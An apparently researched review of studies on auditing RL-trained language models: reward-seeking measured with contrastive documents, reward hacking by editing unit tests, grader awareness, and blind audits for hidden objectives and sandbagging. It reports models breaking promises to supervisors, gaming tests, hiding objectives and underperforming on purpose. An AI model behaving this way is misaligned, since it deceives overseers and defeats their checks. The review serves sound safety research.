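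Adding the direction to the starting checkpoint is a better test of what was available before training. At the strongest dose that passed all the side-effect checks, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 46.7% to 56.9% on 137 questions. DPO reached 75.9% on the same questions, so the moved fraction is 0.35, although nothing moved between checkpoints because the direction came from the starting checkpoint itself. About a third of DPO's improvement was therefore available by strengthening something that already existed. The rest may have needed a more precise adjustment of the same pathway, or something new.

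A larger dose recovered 40% but changed the model's other predictions more than the study allowed. Even at the smaller dose, the result depends on where the direction is added. In Llama-3.2-3B, subtracting it at layer 15 lowered prompt-following by 19.6 points, while subtracting it at layer 21 had no clear effect.

Gupta and Gupta also tested whether the size of the weight changes could replace this work. Across ten trained models, size was only loosely related to the change in behaviour, and two control models with small effects had larger weight changes than either DPO model.

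### Which results concern RL

The two studies by Gupta and his co-authors combine RL with other kinds of training, so readers could easily credit RL with effects found only after SFT or DPO.

| Result | What was compared | Evidence about RL? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight heads reverse most hint errors | Prompts within instruction-tuned models | Not specifically |
| Base weights in six heads change little | Base with SFT or instruction-tuned models | No |
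| Cue effect rises in 12 of 13 tests | DPO with RL checkpoints | Yes, for an unrewarded behaviour |
| Attention swap moves 61% to 73% | DPO with RL checkpoints | Yes, for an unrewarded behaviour |
| Seven or eight of the top eight heads recur | Starting checkpoint with GRPO, SFT and DPO | Yes, but GRPO barely changed the behaviour |
| Subtracting the direction suppresses prompt-following | SFT and DPO models | No |
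| Adding the direction recovers 35% of a gain | Starting checkpoint with DPO | No |

Gupta and Gupta found all eight of the original heads in both GRPO versions they searched. The behaviour of these versions had hardly changed, so there was little reason for the heads to change either. The experiment can't show that a gain from RL runs through an existing pathway, because RL produced no gain in prompt-following.

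The swaps of openings and of "thinking" dimensions do involve gains that RL rewarded. They locate those gains in how the model starts or in its mode of answering, but neither shows whether the model starts or answers that way for the intended reason or because of a correlate. A more direct test would use a run like Yang and colleagues', in which RL taught a model to search the web when it saw an irrelevant source line. An auditor could swap attention patterns between that model and one trained without the pairing, then check whether the needless searches transfer with the patterns.

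### Do circuits move during fine-tuning?

Using heads or directions from the starting checkpoint to explain a trained model assumes that they keep their roles. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, argue that this assumption often fails. They followed Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B through SFT and repeatedly extracted a circuit, the set of connections that matter most for a task. Their circuit distance adds up how much each connection's effect on the output has changed:

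distance = Σ |effect after − effect before|

The distance grew during training on every task they followed. It was usually larger for attention than for MLPs, which they link to attention's role in skills such as copying a pattern, as opposed to stored knowledge. The model's circuits changed even when they selected only questions it already answered correctly. The attention distance was then 0.80 to 1.06 on their scale, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 for tasks on which the model's initial accuracy was below 40%. The distance was substantial when the model trained on one task, and larger when it trained on a second task at the same time.

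The objection matters for the hint study, which relies on attention heads. But a large distance doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit has moved. Suppose two connections each grow from 2 to 4. The distance is 4, although the model uses the same connections as before. If the two instead shrink from 2 to 1 while two unused connections grow from 0 to 1, the distance is also 4, but half of the effect has moved to the new connections. In the two-pathway example, training likewise makes both pathways five times as strong and replaces neither, yet the distance is 4 in log-odds.

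Measurement error may also contribute. Chen and colleagues extracted circuits from two random fifths of the data at a single checkpoint and correlated their rankings of the connections. For attention, the correlation was about 0.45 to 0.53 on the three tasks the model had not mastered, which also had the largest distances. Because circuits from the same checkpoint can differ this much, two checkpoints could appear to differ even if little has changed. The distance between samples at the same checkpoint would be a useful baseline.

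Their freezing experiment is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the distance. They identified 800 important components before training and allowed SFT to change only those. On arithmetic, this worked no better than training 800 random components, while choosing components from the circuit of an already trained model worked better. So the components that mattered in the starting model were a poor guide to which ones training would need. An auditor, however, already has the trained model and doesn't need to make that prediction.

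Gupta and Gupta tracked their direction during DPO. By step 160 of 800, the model had made about 90% of its improvement on questions like those in its training, and the direction's cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.968 at every checkpoint they measured. Together with the recurring heads, this is good evidence that one coarse map stayed useful through a large change in behaviour. It is consistent with the changes in circuit distance, because eight heads and one direction can stay in place while thousands of connections around them become stronger or weaker. Gupta and Gupta point out that the model could have developed new computation in places they didn't measure.

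Neither side of this disagreement tests a large RL gain. Cai et al. and Shi et al. found that RL changes weights and features less than imitation does, which is some reason to expect maps to last longer under RL. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) provides a counterexample. It tests a direction related to good and bad outcomes in Qwen3-4B before and after RL on mazes. Removing the direction weakened the effect of outcome cues on the model's choice of action by 2% before RL and 19% afterwards. An auditor with only the earlier result would have dismissed a direction that the trained model had come to depend on.

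The safest use of a starting checkpoint is therefore to suggest candidates, which the auditor then retests in the trained model. The auditor should also search the trained model afresh for heads or directions, as Gupta and Gupta did, because retesting the old candidates could not reveal a pathway that became important only during training.

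## Testing whether a model acts for its grader's approval

Every reward in RL comes from a grader, so the grader's approval always correlates with the intended reason for a behaviour. Developers who find that a model relies on the word "burglary" can train it on harmful requests that don't contain the word. They can't do the same for approval, because no answer earns reward without it. When the grader and the developers agree, a model that pursues approval earns the same reward as one that does what the developers intend, but it earns more when the grader makes a mistake.

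A model can't observe approval before it acts, so its behaviour can depend only on what it expects the grader to reward. To measure a cue effect, an auditor has to change that expectation while keeping the task the same.

### Reward-seeking, reward hacking and metagaming

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor in deployment. Reward-seeking can also vary with the task, since a model may think about graders when writing code but not when chatting.

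Reward hacking is a behaviour and reward-seeking is a motive, so either can occur without the other. A model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" may do so by rote, without representing a grader. A reward-seeker may never cheat if it believes that the grader rewards honest work. Metagaming, a term from Schoen and Nitishinskaya, means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task describes. A model can metagame and still do what the user wants.

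Several motives fit the definition of reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which builds on the behavioral selection model, describes an AI that wants reward for the whole training episode, one that wants it only for its current action, and one that wants to be deployed whether or not this earns reward. Højmark and colleagues deliberately don't separate these motives from each other or from scheming, so a positive result on their test doesn't show what the model would do when nobody is grading it.

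Redwood Research also discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container. An AI that cares only about reward in the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developers then decide not to deploy it. But the AI may not believe the offer, since the developers could interrupt it and train against what it did. Training against bad results could just teach it to distrust such offers.

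### What written reasoning can show

Some models mention their graders in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues gave a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 a prompt that asked for a random odd number but also contained stray metadata describing a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. The researchers chose this transcript by hand, but they also give overall rates for two o3 checkpoints on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The models reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. If both figures cover the same transcripts, at least 7% contain such an action without any reasoning about graders, so an auditor can't conclude that the grader had no influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

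Reasoning that mentions the grader is also hard to interpret. A model may consider the grader, the user and company policy, and the text doesn't show which of them determined its choice. Sometimes the reasoning reverses what the choice appears to show. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that. Scoring only the final choice would count this as loyalty to users.

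That is also why the researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt. A capable model may not believe the statement, or may assume it is a test and do what it thinks the real evaluator wants.

### Changing the belief outside the prompt

The researchers instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on articles, memos and other texts written as though some claim were true. They chose three pairs of coding styles with no correct answer: building a list with a one-line list comprehension or a for-loop, using single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping when one occurs. A language model then wrote documents in which one of four authorities preferred one of the styles: OpenAI's automated code grader, the users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law.

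Each combination of authority and style had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The documents described what the authority wanted but never how AI models responded, because a model could have imitated described responses regardless of the authority's wishes.

In early experiments, the researchers gave a model documents about only one authority. This failed even on models they had trained to please a known authority, because the change in style was about the same whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer. A model could therefore adopt the grader's preferred style because it assumes that users share the preference.

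The solution was to give the grader and a rival authority opposite preferences. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents in which the grader G prefers style f and the rival D prefers its opposite, ¬f. They fine-tuned a second copy with the preferences swapped. The grader gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of valid answers that use style f. A positive gap means that the model's style follows the grader more than the rival. The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, to allow for styles that are already very common or very rare.

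The gap reflects the difference between the grader's influence and the rival's. Suppose that believing the grader prefers f adds g to the log-odds of using f, believing it prefers ¬f subtracts g, and beliefs about the rival's preference have the same effects with size d. The first copy's log-odds are then base + g − d and the second copy's are base − g + d, so the gap is 2(g − d). It is 2 if g = 1 and d = 0, and also if g = 3 and d = 2. A gap of zero could mean that neither authority influences the model or that both influence it equally.

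### The gap over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They scored the copies on 14 coding evaluations and calculated each evaluation's gap from about 1,800 answers.

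The average gap over all 14 rose from the early checkpoint to the late one against each of the three rivals. The table gives the estimated probability that the late gap is larger than the early one.

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against European law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
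| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The remaining ten evaluations put the coding task inside a situation such as an audit or a shutdown, but score only the code's style. Across all 14, the probability exceeds 0.95 in 27 of 42 comparisons. The rise is therefore broad but not universal, and it probably reversed on the ethical dilemmas in the comparison with users.

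These probabilities account for the limited number of answers but not for variation between fine-tuning runs, because the researchers trained each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. That range understates the variation, because any two of the five training sets shared over 80% of their documents and the runs used an earlier recipe. Still, the grader comparisons at each checkpoint use 18 separately fine-tuned copies, so one or two unlucky runs could hardly explain the average.

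When the researchers set users, leadership and European law against one another, the gaps changed much less. They conclude that RL mainly increased the model's sensitivity to the grader. In the simple model, however, these control gaps show only that the other three influences moved together. If all three fell by the same amount while the grader's influence stayed constant, every grader gap would rise and the control gaps would not change. RL would then have made the grader relatively more important without strengthening the pathway from beliefs about the grader.

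Such a fall is possible, because a model with more RL experience might find it less plausible that anyone except an automated grader cares about quotation marks. To check, the researchers asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate the realism of the documents on a 20-point scale. The ratings fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points, with roughly similar falls for all authorities. The researchers call this weak evidence, because a model's explicit rating may not reflect how far the training changed its beliefs. A better test would use documents in which the grader prefers f and everyone else is indifferent. This would remove the rival's influence, and the stated indifference would make belief transfer less likely.

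Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning. Among the longest reasoning texts on the ten added evaluations, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11%. To check whether better recall explains the growing gap, the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled at least one authority's preference correctly and none wrongly. The average gap still rose, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each added evaluation, so only seven or eight of the 14 evaluations remained for each grader comparison.

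The filter also doesn't require the model to recall both preferences. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader likes single quotes, doesn't mention that the leadership likes double quotes, and uses single quotes. The filter would keep this answer. The gap could therefore rise because later checkpoints recall the grader's preference more often, even if they would give it no extra weight when they recalled both.

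### When the grader's preference concerns honesty

Little is at stake in coding style, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with documents about honesty. In one set, the grader rewards completing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands completion at all costs. The fine-tuned models then worked on a coding task that required an editing tool. To get permission to finish it, they had to promise a supervisor that they would never use that tool.

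With about 300 samples per condition, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after the first set of documents and 9% after the second. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. The gap between the two sets grew from 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds.

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before any of this fine-tuning, so the documents about a grader that wants results did not make an honest model dishonest. The other set had the larger effect. It made a model that usually broke its promise almost always keep it, even though the leadership in those documents preferred completion. On the early checkpoint, both sets pushed the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that so many documents about honesty made honesty more salient, regardless of who was supposed to value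 it.

In a transcript from the late checkpoint, the model recalls that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which will fail if the model admits defeat, and it plans to make the promise and break it. A reward-seeking model would reason this way, though the researchers chose the transcript by hand.

In the second honesty test, the models had to file regulatory reports when honest numbers would have bad consequences. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one, so the first result is less likely to depend on details of the promise scenario. But both tests used the same fine-tuned copies, so a chance effect of their training would affect both. The honesty experiments also used only the grader and leadership pair, without the control pairs from the style experiments.

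### Does the gap find a known preference?

To validate the measure, the researchers built three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had the model work on tasks where the grader, users and leadership wanted different things, and kept the runs in which it served the chosen authority. They rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared as its own goal, then fine-tuned a copy on the edited runs. They trained each organism on about 34 million tokens, without RL.

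On the short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom all three organisms served. For example, the organism that served the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On the other three evaluations, the test still worked for the grader and leadership organisms, but the organism that served users scored slightly in the grader's favour.

The researchers attribute the failure more to the user organism than to the test. Before the organism's training, gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the training moved the gap towards users on all four evaluations. The user organism was also the weakest of the three. When asked directly whom it served, it named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own authorities 99% and 94% of the time. This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result. It also means that the sign of a gap can be misleading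 about what a model has just been trained to value, even when training moved the gap in the right direction. The o3 result is about change, so the failure affects it less than it would affect a verdict on a single finished model.

For a second check, Redwood Research provided two models that had learned through RL to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for its cheating version. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points before the training and 15 after. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss model had become more reward-seeking than the Kimi model.

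The documents never mentioned editing tests, so something more general than that trick must have changed. Højmark and colleagues use the result both to validate their test and to argue that learning to hack makes a model more reward-seeking. The larger gap can't fully serve both purposes, because using it to validate the test assumes that the cheating models are reward-seekers, and using it to learn about the models assumes that the test works. Redwood's impression, based on only two models, gives a little independent support.

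### What the fine-tuning changes

The test measures fine-tuned copies of a model but is used to draw conclusions about the original. Fine-tuning on twenty million tokens of documents can change more than one belief, and here it weakened the preference the test was supposed to measure. The three organisms acted for their own authority in 67% to 72% of held-out conflicts before this fine-tuning and in 37% to 46% afterwards, which was still about three times the rate for either other authority.

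The cheating models changed too. The researchers gave them a programming problem with three valid tests and a fourth that contradicted the first, so only cheating could satisfy all four. After the documents, the gpt-oss cheater edited the test file in 2% of runs, no more than the ordinary model did. It still got the contradictory test to pass in 39% of runs, mostly by writing a special case into its solution. The ordinary model got that test to pass in 16% of runs. The Kimi cheater still edited tests in 13% of runs, while ordinary Kimi never did.

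The researchers had also changed the usual method to make the models recall the new claims more readily, because models that could recite a claim often didn't use it when they wrote code. They did not compare the copies with the original models on a wide range of unrelated prompts. If a future audit finds no gap, the auditor won't know whether the grader's approval has no effect on the model's behaviour or the documents failed to take effect. More capable models may also come to recognize such beliefs as planted, though a scan of about 80,000 answers found no clear case of this.

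A model's loyalties can affect what it remembers as well as what it chooses, which further complicates the test. After reading that European law favoured comprehensions and the leadership favoured loops, the leadership organism correctly stated the law's preference only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it only on the documents about the law, it answered correctly every time. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then reasoned about what the leadership would want it to say. In others, it attributed the leadership's preference to the law.

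A large grader gap is therefore compatible with at least two pathways. In the first, the model retrieves both authorities' preferences and follows the grader's. In the second, a coding task leads the model to retrieve only the grader's preference, which it then follows. Reminding the model of the other authority's preference would change its behaviour much more in the second case. The gap shows that behaviour depends on a belief about the grader, but it doesn't show which pathway links that belief to the behaviour.

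The two copies would be well suited to finding it because they come from the same checkpoint and were trained on matching documents with the preferences swapped. An auditor could give both the same coding task, copy activations from one to the other, and see at which layers and tokens this also transfers the preferred style. Højmark and colleagues studied only behaviour and written reasoning.

### Understanding a loophole before using it

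A model can pursue a grader's approval by cheating only if it can tell what the grader would accept. Beigi and colleagues tracked this capacity during RL. They call it PRIME ("proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation") and divide it into three abilities: judging whether a solution solves the task, predicting whether it will pass the training tests, and identifying how a wrong solution could pass.

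The main experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competitive programming problems. The tests that set the reward were incomplete and had three loopholes. One loophole let the model return an object that compares as equal to any value. A second, complete set of tests, not used in training, showed which accepted solutions were hacks.

The researchers measured PRIME in three ways. Two other language models scored the reasoning the model wrote as it worked and its answers to direct questions about a given solution. The researchers also looked for directions in the model's activations while it read those questions. For their main score, they asked every checkpoint these questions about the same fixed set of hacks and calculated the share of hacks for which all three abilities scored at least 4 out of 5.

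Self-assessment passed the researchers' threshold first, at about step 27, followed by prediction of the tests at step 47 and reasoning about loopholes at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two checkpoints in a row, began at about step 164, some 40 steps after the combined score passed 0.35 at step 124. The length of this gap depends on the thresholds, and the researchers call 0.35 descriptive.

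The table shows how the score forecast the hack rate 20 steps later, based on 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began.

| Current hack rate | Later rate, low PRIME score | Later rate, middle score | Later rate, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| In between | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A checkpoint that rarely hacked but had a high score went on to hack more than one that already hacked often but had a low score. The score might therefore be a useful warning, but the comparison holds only the current hack rate fixed, not the step number. High scores come later in a run, closer to the point where hacking usually begins, so the step number alone might forecast hacking nearly as well.

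The same PRIME score can precede heavy hacking or almost none, depending on what the reward accepts, which limits its use as a forecast. At step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued one copy's training with the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while its PRIME score stayed near 0.73. The model still understood the loopholes but had mostly stopped using them, so a pathway can be present without the behaviour relying on it.

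When the old tests returned after 80 steps, the model took 22 steps to resume sustained hacking, compared with 164 from the original checkpoint. Beigi and colleagues see the surviving knowledge as a likely reason. A simpler explanation is that the model still hacked in 3% of its answers, so GRPO could reinforce those hacks immediately, whereas the original model first had to discover how to hack.

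In other copies, the researchers closed two loopholes and left one open. Between 85% and 91% of hacks then used the remaining loophole, and the model got better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more. This is evidence against the model having memorized a single trick, although all three loopholes were available earlier in training.

About a third of the loophole knowledge that the model showed when asked directly was missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. This does not prove that the model had concealed that knowledge, because it may have worked out the loophole only when asked how a wrong solution might pass.

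### Removing the PRIME directions

For each ability, Beigi and colleagues built a difference-in-means direction at step 200, using the last token before the answer. They contrasted questions on which the model scored high with those on which it scored low. On held-out examples, the directions had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90.

Removing all three directions while the model solved problems lowered its hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions built from shuffled labels did. Its coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction associated with coding success lowered it to 0.44, so the drop in hacking wasn't just a loss of programming skill. The directions were also found while the model assessed finished solutions, a different task, which makes their effect on how it writes new ones more informative.

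Along with hacks, the removal reduced honest but incomplete solutions that passed the training tests. It also increased ordinary failures. The directions may represent what the tests check, which a model needs to pass them honestly or dishonestly. Beigi and colleagues conclude that PRIME helps cause behaviour that depends on the evaluator, but they don't present the removal as a way to stop hacking without side effects.

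The PRIME score also rose with misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, and across checkpoints it accounted for 77% of the variance in those answers. Both quantities grow during training, so we would expect a strong correlation. The researchers point out that PRIME rose about 45 steps earlier, but one quantity can cross its threshold first without causing the other to rise.

### Grader awareness in Anthropic's models

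Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has looked for related signs in its own training runs and published the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of the card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Anthropic monitored the model's activations and detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Outputs from early snapshots of the model also included open speculation about what a grader would check.

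The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) adds evidence on causes from linear probes, which showed that Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easily a model could exploit them for reward. This difference grew during training, and so did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Anthropic detected this reasoning mainly with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, and checked the findings with probes built from contrasting pairs of prompts. Its attempt to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders failed.

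Most of the awareness looked like a passive expectation of being graded, but some descriptions suggested that the model was deliberately trying to satisfy a grader it assumed was there. Both kinds of awareness were more common in coding environments with exploitable graders.

As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, these measurements concern awareness. A model can know that its work will be graded without doing the work for the grade. Anthropic came closer to testing whether the model works for the grade by steering it away from three directions for grader awareness. Behaviours that Anthropic thought graders encouraged became less frequent, and the model's reward fell. These behaviours were mostly habits of style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

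Steering can weaken a model's representation of a grader to test whether a behaviour depends on it. Contrastive documents change what the grader is supposed to want, which tests whether the behaviour changes to match. A model that writes tidier code whenever it expects a grader would write less tidy code when steering weakens that representation, but it might not adopt whatever style the documents say the grader prefers.

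Anthropic also changed some training environments to look more like real use. This considerably altered several of the same coding habits but reduced grader awareness only modestly at most. Something other than grader awareness must therefore contribute to those habits, which the steering experiment alone would not have shown.

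## Trying the methods where the true reason is known

When an auditor concludes that a commercial model works for its grader's approval, nobody can check that conclusion against a known answer. To find out how far to trust a method, researchers test it on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known trait. One team trains the models and keeps the traits secret. A second team, or an AI agent, examines the models with a fixed set of tools and a limited budget, then reports its conclusion about each one.

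Comparing these verdicts with the truth gives two numbers. The catch rate is the share of models with the trait that the audit flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of models without it that the audit flags. An auditor who flags every model has a perfect catch rate, so the test has to include models without the trait. This is especially important for tools such as a crosscoder that reserves features for the trained model, because it produces suspect features even if RL created nothing new.

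### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 10% of training runs produce a model that relies on a correlate. An audit catches 80% of these models and raises a false alarm on 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 rely on the correlate and the audit flags 80 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 that rely on the intended reason. Only 80 of its 260 alarms are right, or 31%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

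where p is the share of runs that learned the correlate, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

On a benchmark where half the models have learned the correlate, 80% of the same audit's alarms are correct, but the share falls to 4% if only 1% of runs learn it. A developer therefore can't expect the share of correct alarms on a benchmark to hold in practice.

The audit is more useful for clearing models than for flagging them. It passes 740 of the 1,000 runs, of which 20 rely on the correlate, so a pass lowers the risk from 10% to 2.7%. For 90% of its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% without it catching fewer bad models. Requiring a second, equally good audit to raise an alarm too would increase the share of correct alarms to 64%, but only if the two audits make their mistakes independently, which is probably not true of two probes built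 from the same contrasting sentences.

Showing with 95% confidence that an audit's false-alarm rate is below 1% takes roughly 300 harmless models without a single false alarm. An audit that raises no false alarms on ten harmless models could still have a rate of 26%, since at that rate it would raise none on ten models about 5% of the time. No game or benchmark described below includes close to 300 harmless models.

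### Hidden objectives

The best-known blind audit is a game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective, pleasing reward models, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The tools included SAEs, and teams identified the objective by inspecting active features, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026).

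This shows that auditors can find such an objective, but results from four teams examining one model don't establish how often auditors would succeed on other models. The game also had no harmless models as decoys. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included decoys in a blind game about models that hide their abilities. The auditors first judged one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In a second round with more tools, they judged two of five correctly.

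Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The models cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that special-cases the tests of an impossible problem. For each behaviour, they trained two models on conversations that demonstrate it and two on documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

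The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups and had one further tool in 12 of them. Five of these tools use the model's internals: SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which translates an intermediate activation into the tokens it points towards) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words). The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set-up and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden behaviour.

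The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools also only question the model, but they use a helper model to write many varied prompts, run them all and give the agent the results. Success reached 58.0% when these prompts were raw text for the model to continue, 53.2% when the model had to write the user's next message, and 51.6% when the helper supplied the first words of the model's answer. The same three techniques did no better than chat without the helper.

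The tools that examine a model's internals helped only on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations, and lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training against confession. Steering towards honesty was the worst tool overall, with a success rate of 22.3%. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false confessions.

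Internal tools helped in some cases. In one of the document-trained models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation once in 16 runs with chat, 8 times with SAEs and 14 times with activation oracles. But it found the bias 15 times with each of two bulk questioning tools. With the model that special-cases tests, the SAEs showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. This failure was partly the agent's, so a stronger auditor might get more out of the same tool.

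The scoring is generous. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and nine wrong guesses are not penalised if the tenth is right, so the success rates do not measure false alarms. The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may favour the tools over plain chat.

The test models' stated behaviours also need checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Under criteria registered in advance, a model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only 7 of the 13 passed, so an auditor who reports no hidden behaviour in one of the other six may be right. The study's own fine-tuning method worked on all seven, but a method that works 65% of the time would also succeed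 on all seven about once in 20 attempts.

### Which features does a decision depend on?

AuditBench tests methods for finding out what a model does. An auditor of RL usually knows that already and wants to know which feature of the situation the behaviour depends on. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a test much closer to this question. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed attributes. Each copy follows a secret decision tree that uses one to four of them.

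A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation naming other attributes, and a third learned no explanation. The auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The researchers also used F1 to score how well the attributes the agent named matched those in the tree.

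| Evidence besides the ten decisions | Correct predictions, no explanation trained | Truthful explanations | False explanations | Attribute F1, no explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
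| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| None, but a program searches all possible trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 68.0% |

Asking the model works best if its explanations are true, but makes the predictions slightly worse if they aren't. Of the tools that use the model's internals, only gradients and relevance patching, a refined form of gradient attribution, reliably help, improving the predictions by about 3 to 6 points.

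The last row makes this gain less impressive. The program predicts by taking a vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples, without using the model's internals. When the explanations are false, it predicts as well as relevance patching does. Some of the gain over the agent without tools could therefore come from making up for the agent's weak reasoning about the examples. However, the program relies on the rule being a tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

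Relevance patching scores ten points higher than the program at naming the right attributes, which is closer to what an auditor needs. Zhong and colleagues also found why the other tools fail. Whether the tree used an attribute accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only 2% of the variation in logit-lens scores. The logit-lens scores depended mostly on which attribute was being scored, whether or not the decision used it, and probes have the same weakness.

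Damage from the training may explain part of the poor results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 of the released models and found that their reasoning on ordinary maths questions was easy to tell apart from the original Gemma's. When they retrained the same rules into Gemma with DPO, the models kept more of their general abilities. The logit lens's recovery of the rule improved most in the models whose general abilities improved most. This is a correlation, but it's a reason not to reject a tool because it failed on damaged models.

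### Traces of narrow training

Damage can also make an audit too easy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a study published at the ICLR conference in 2026, examined 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Some believed false facts, some gave bad advice, one loved cats, and some played a game about a secret word. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the trait. For each of the first five tokens, they computed

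δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

where h is the activation in the middle layer.

This average was enough to show what each model had learned in training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, translating δ into tokens produced words like "Culinary". Adding δ to the model's activations while it wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist made it write about baking cakes. The model with a preference for cats had been trained only on number sequences, but its δ translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

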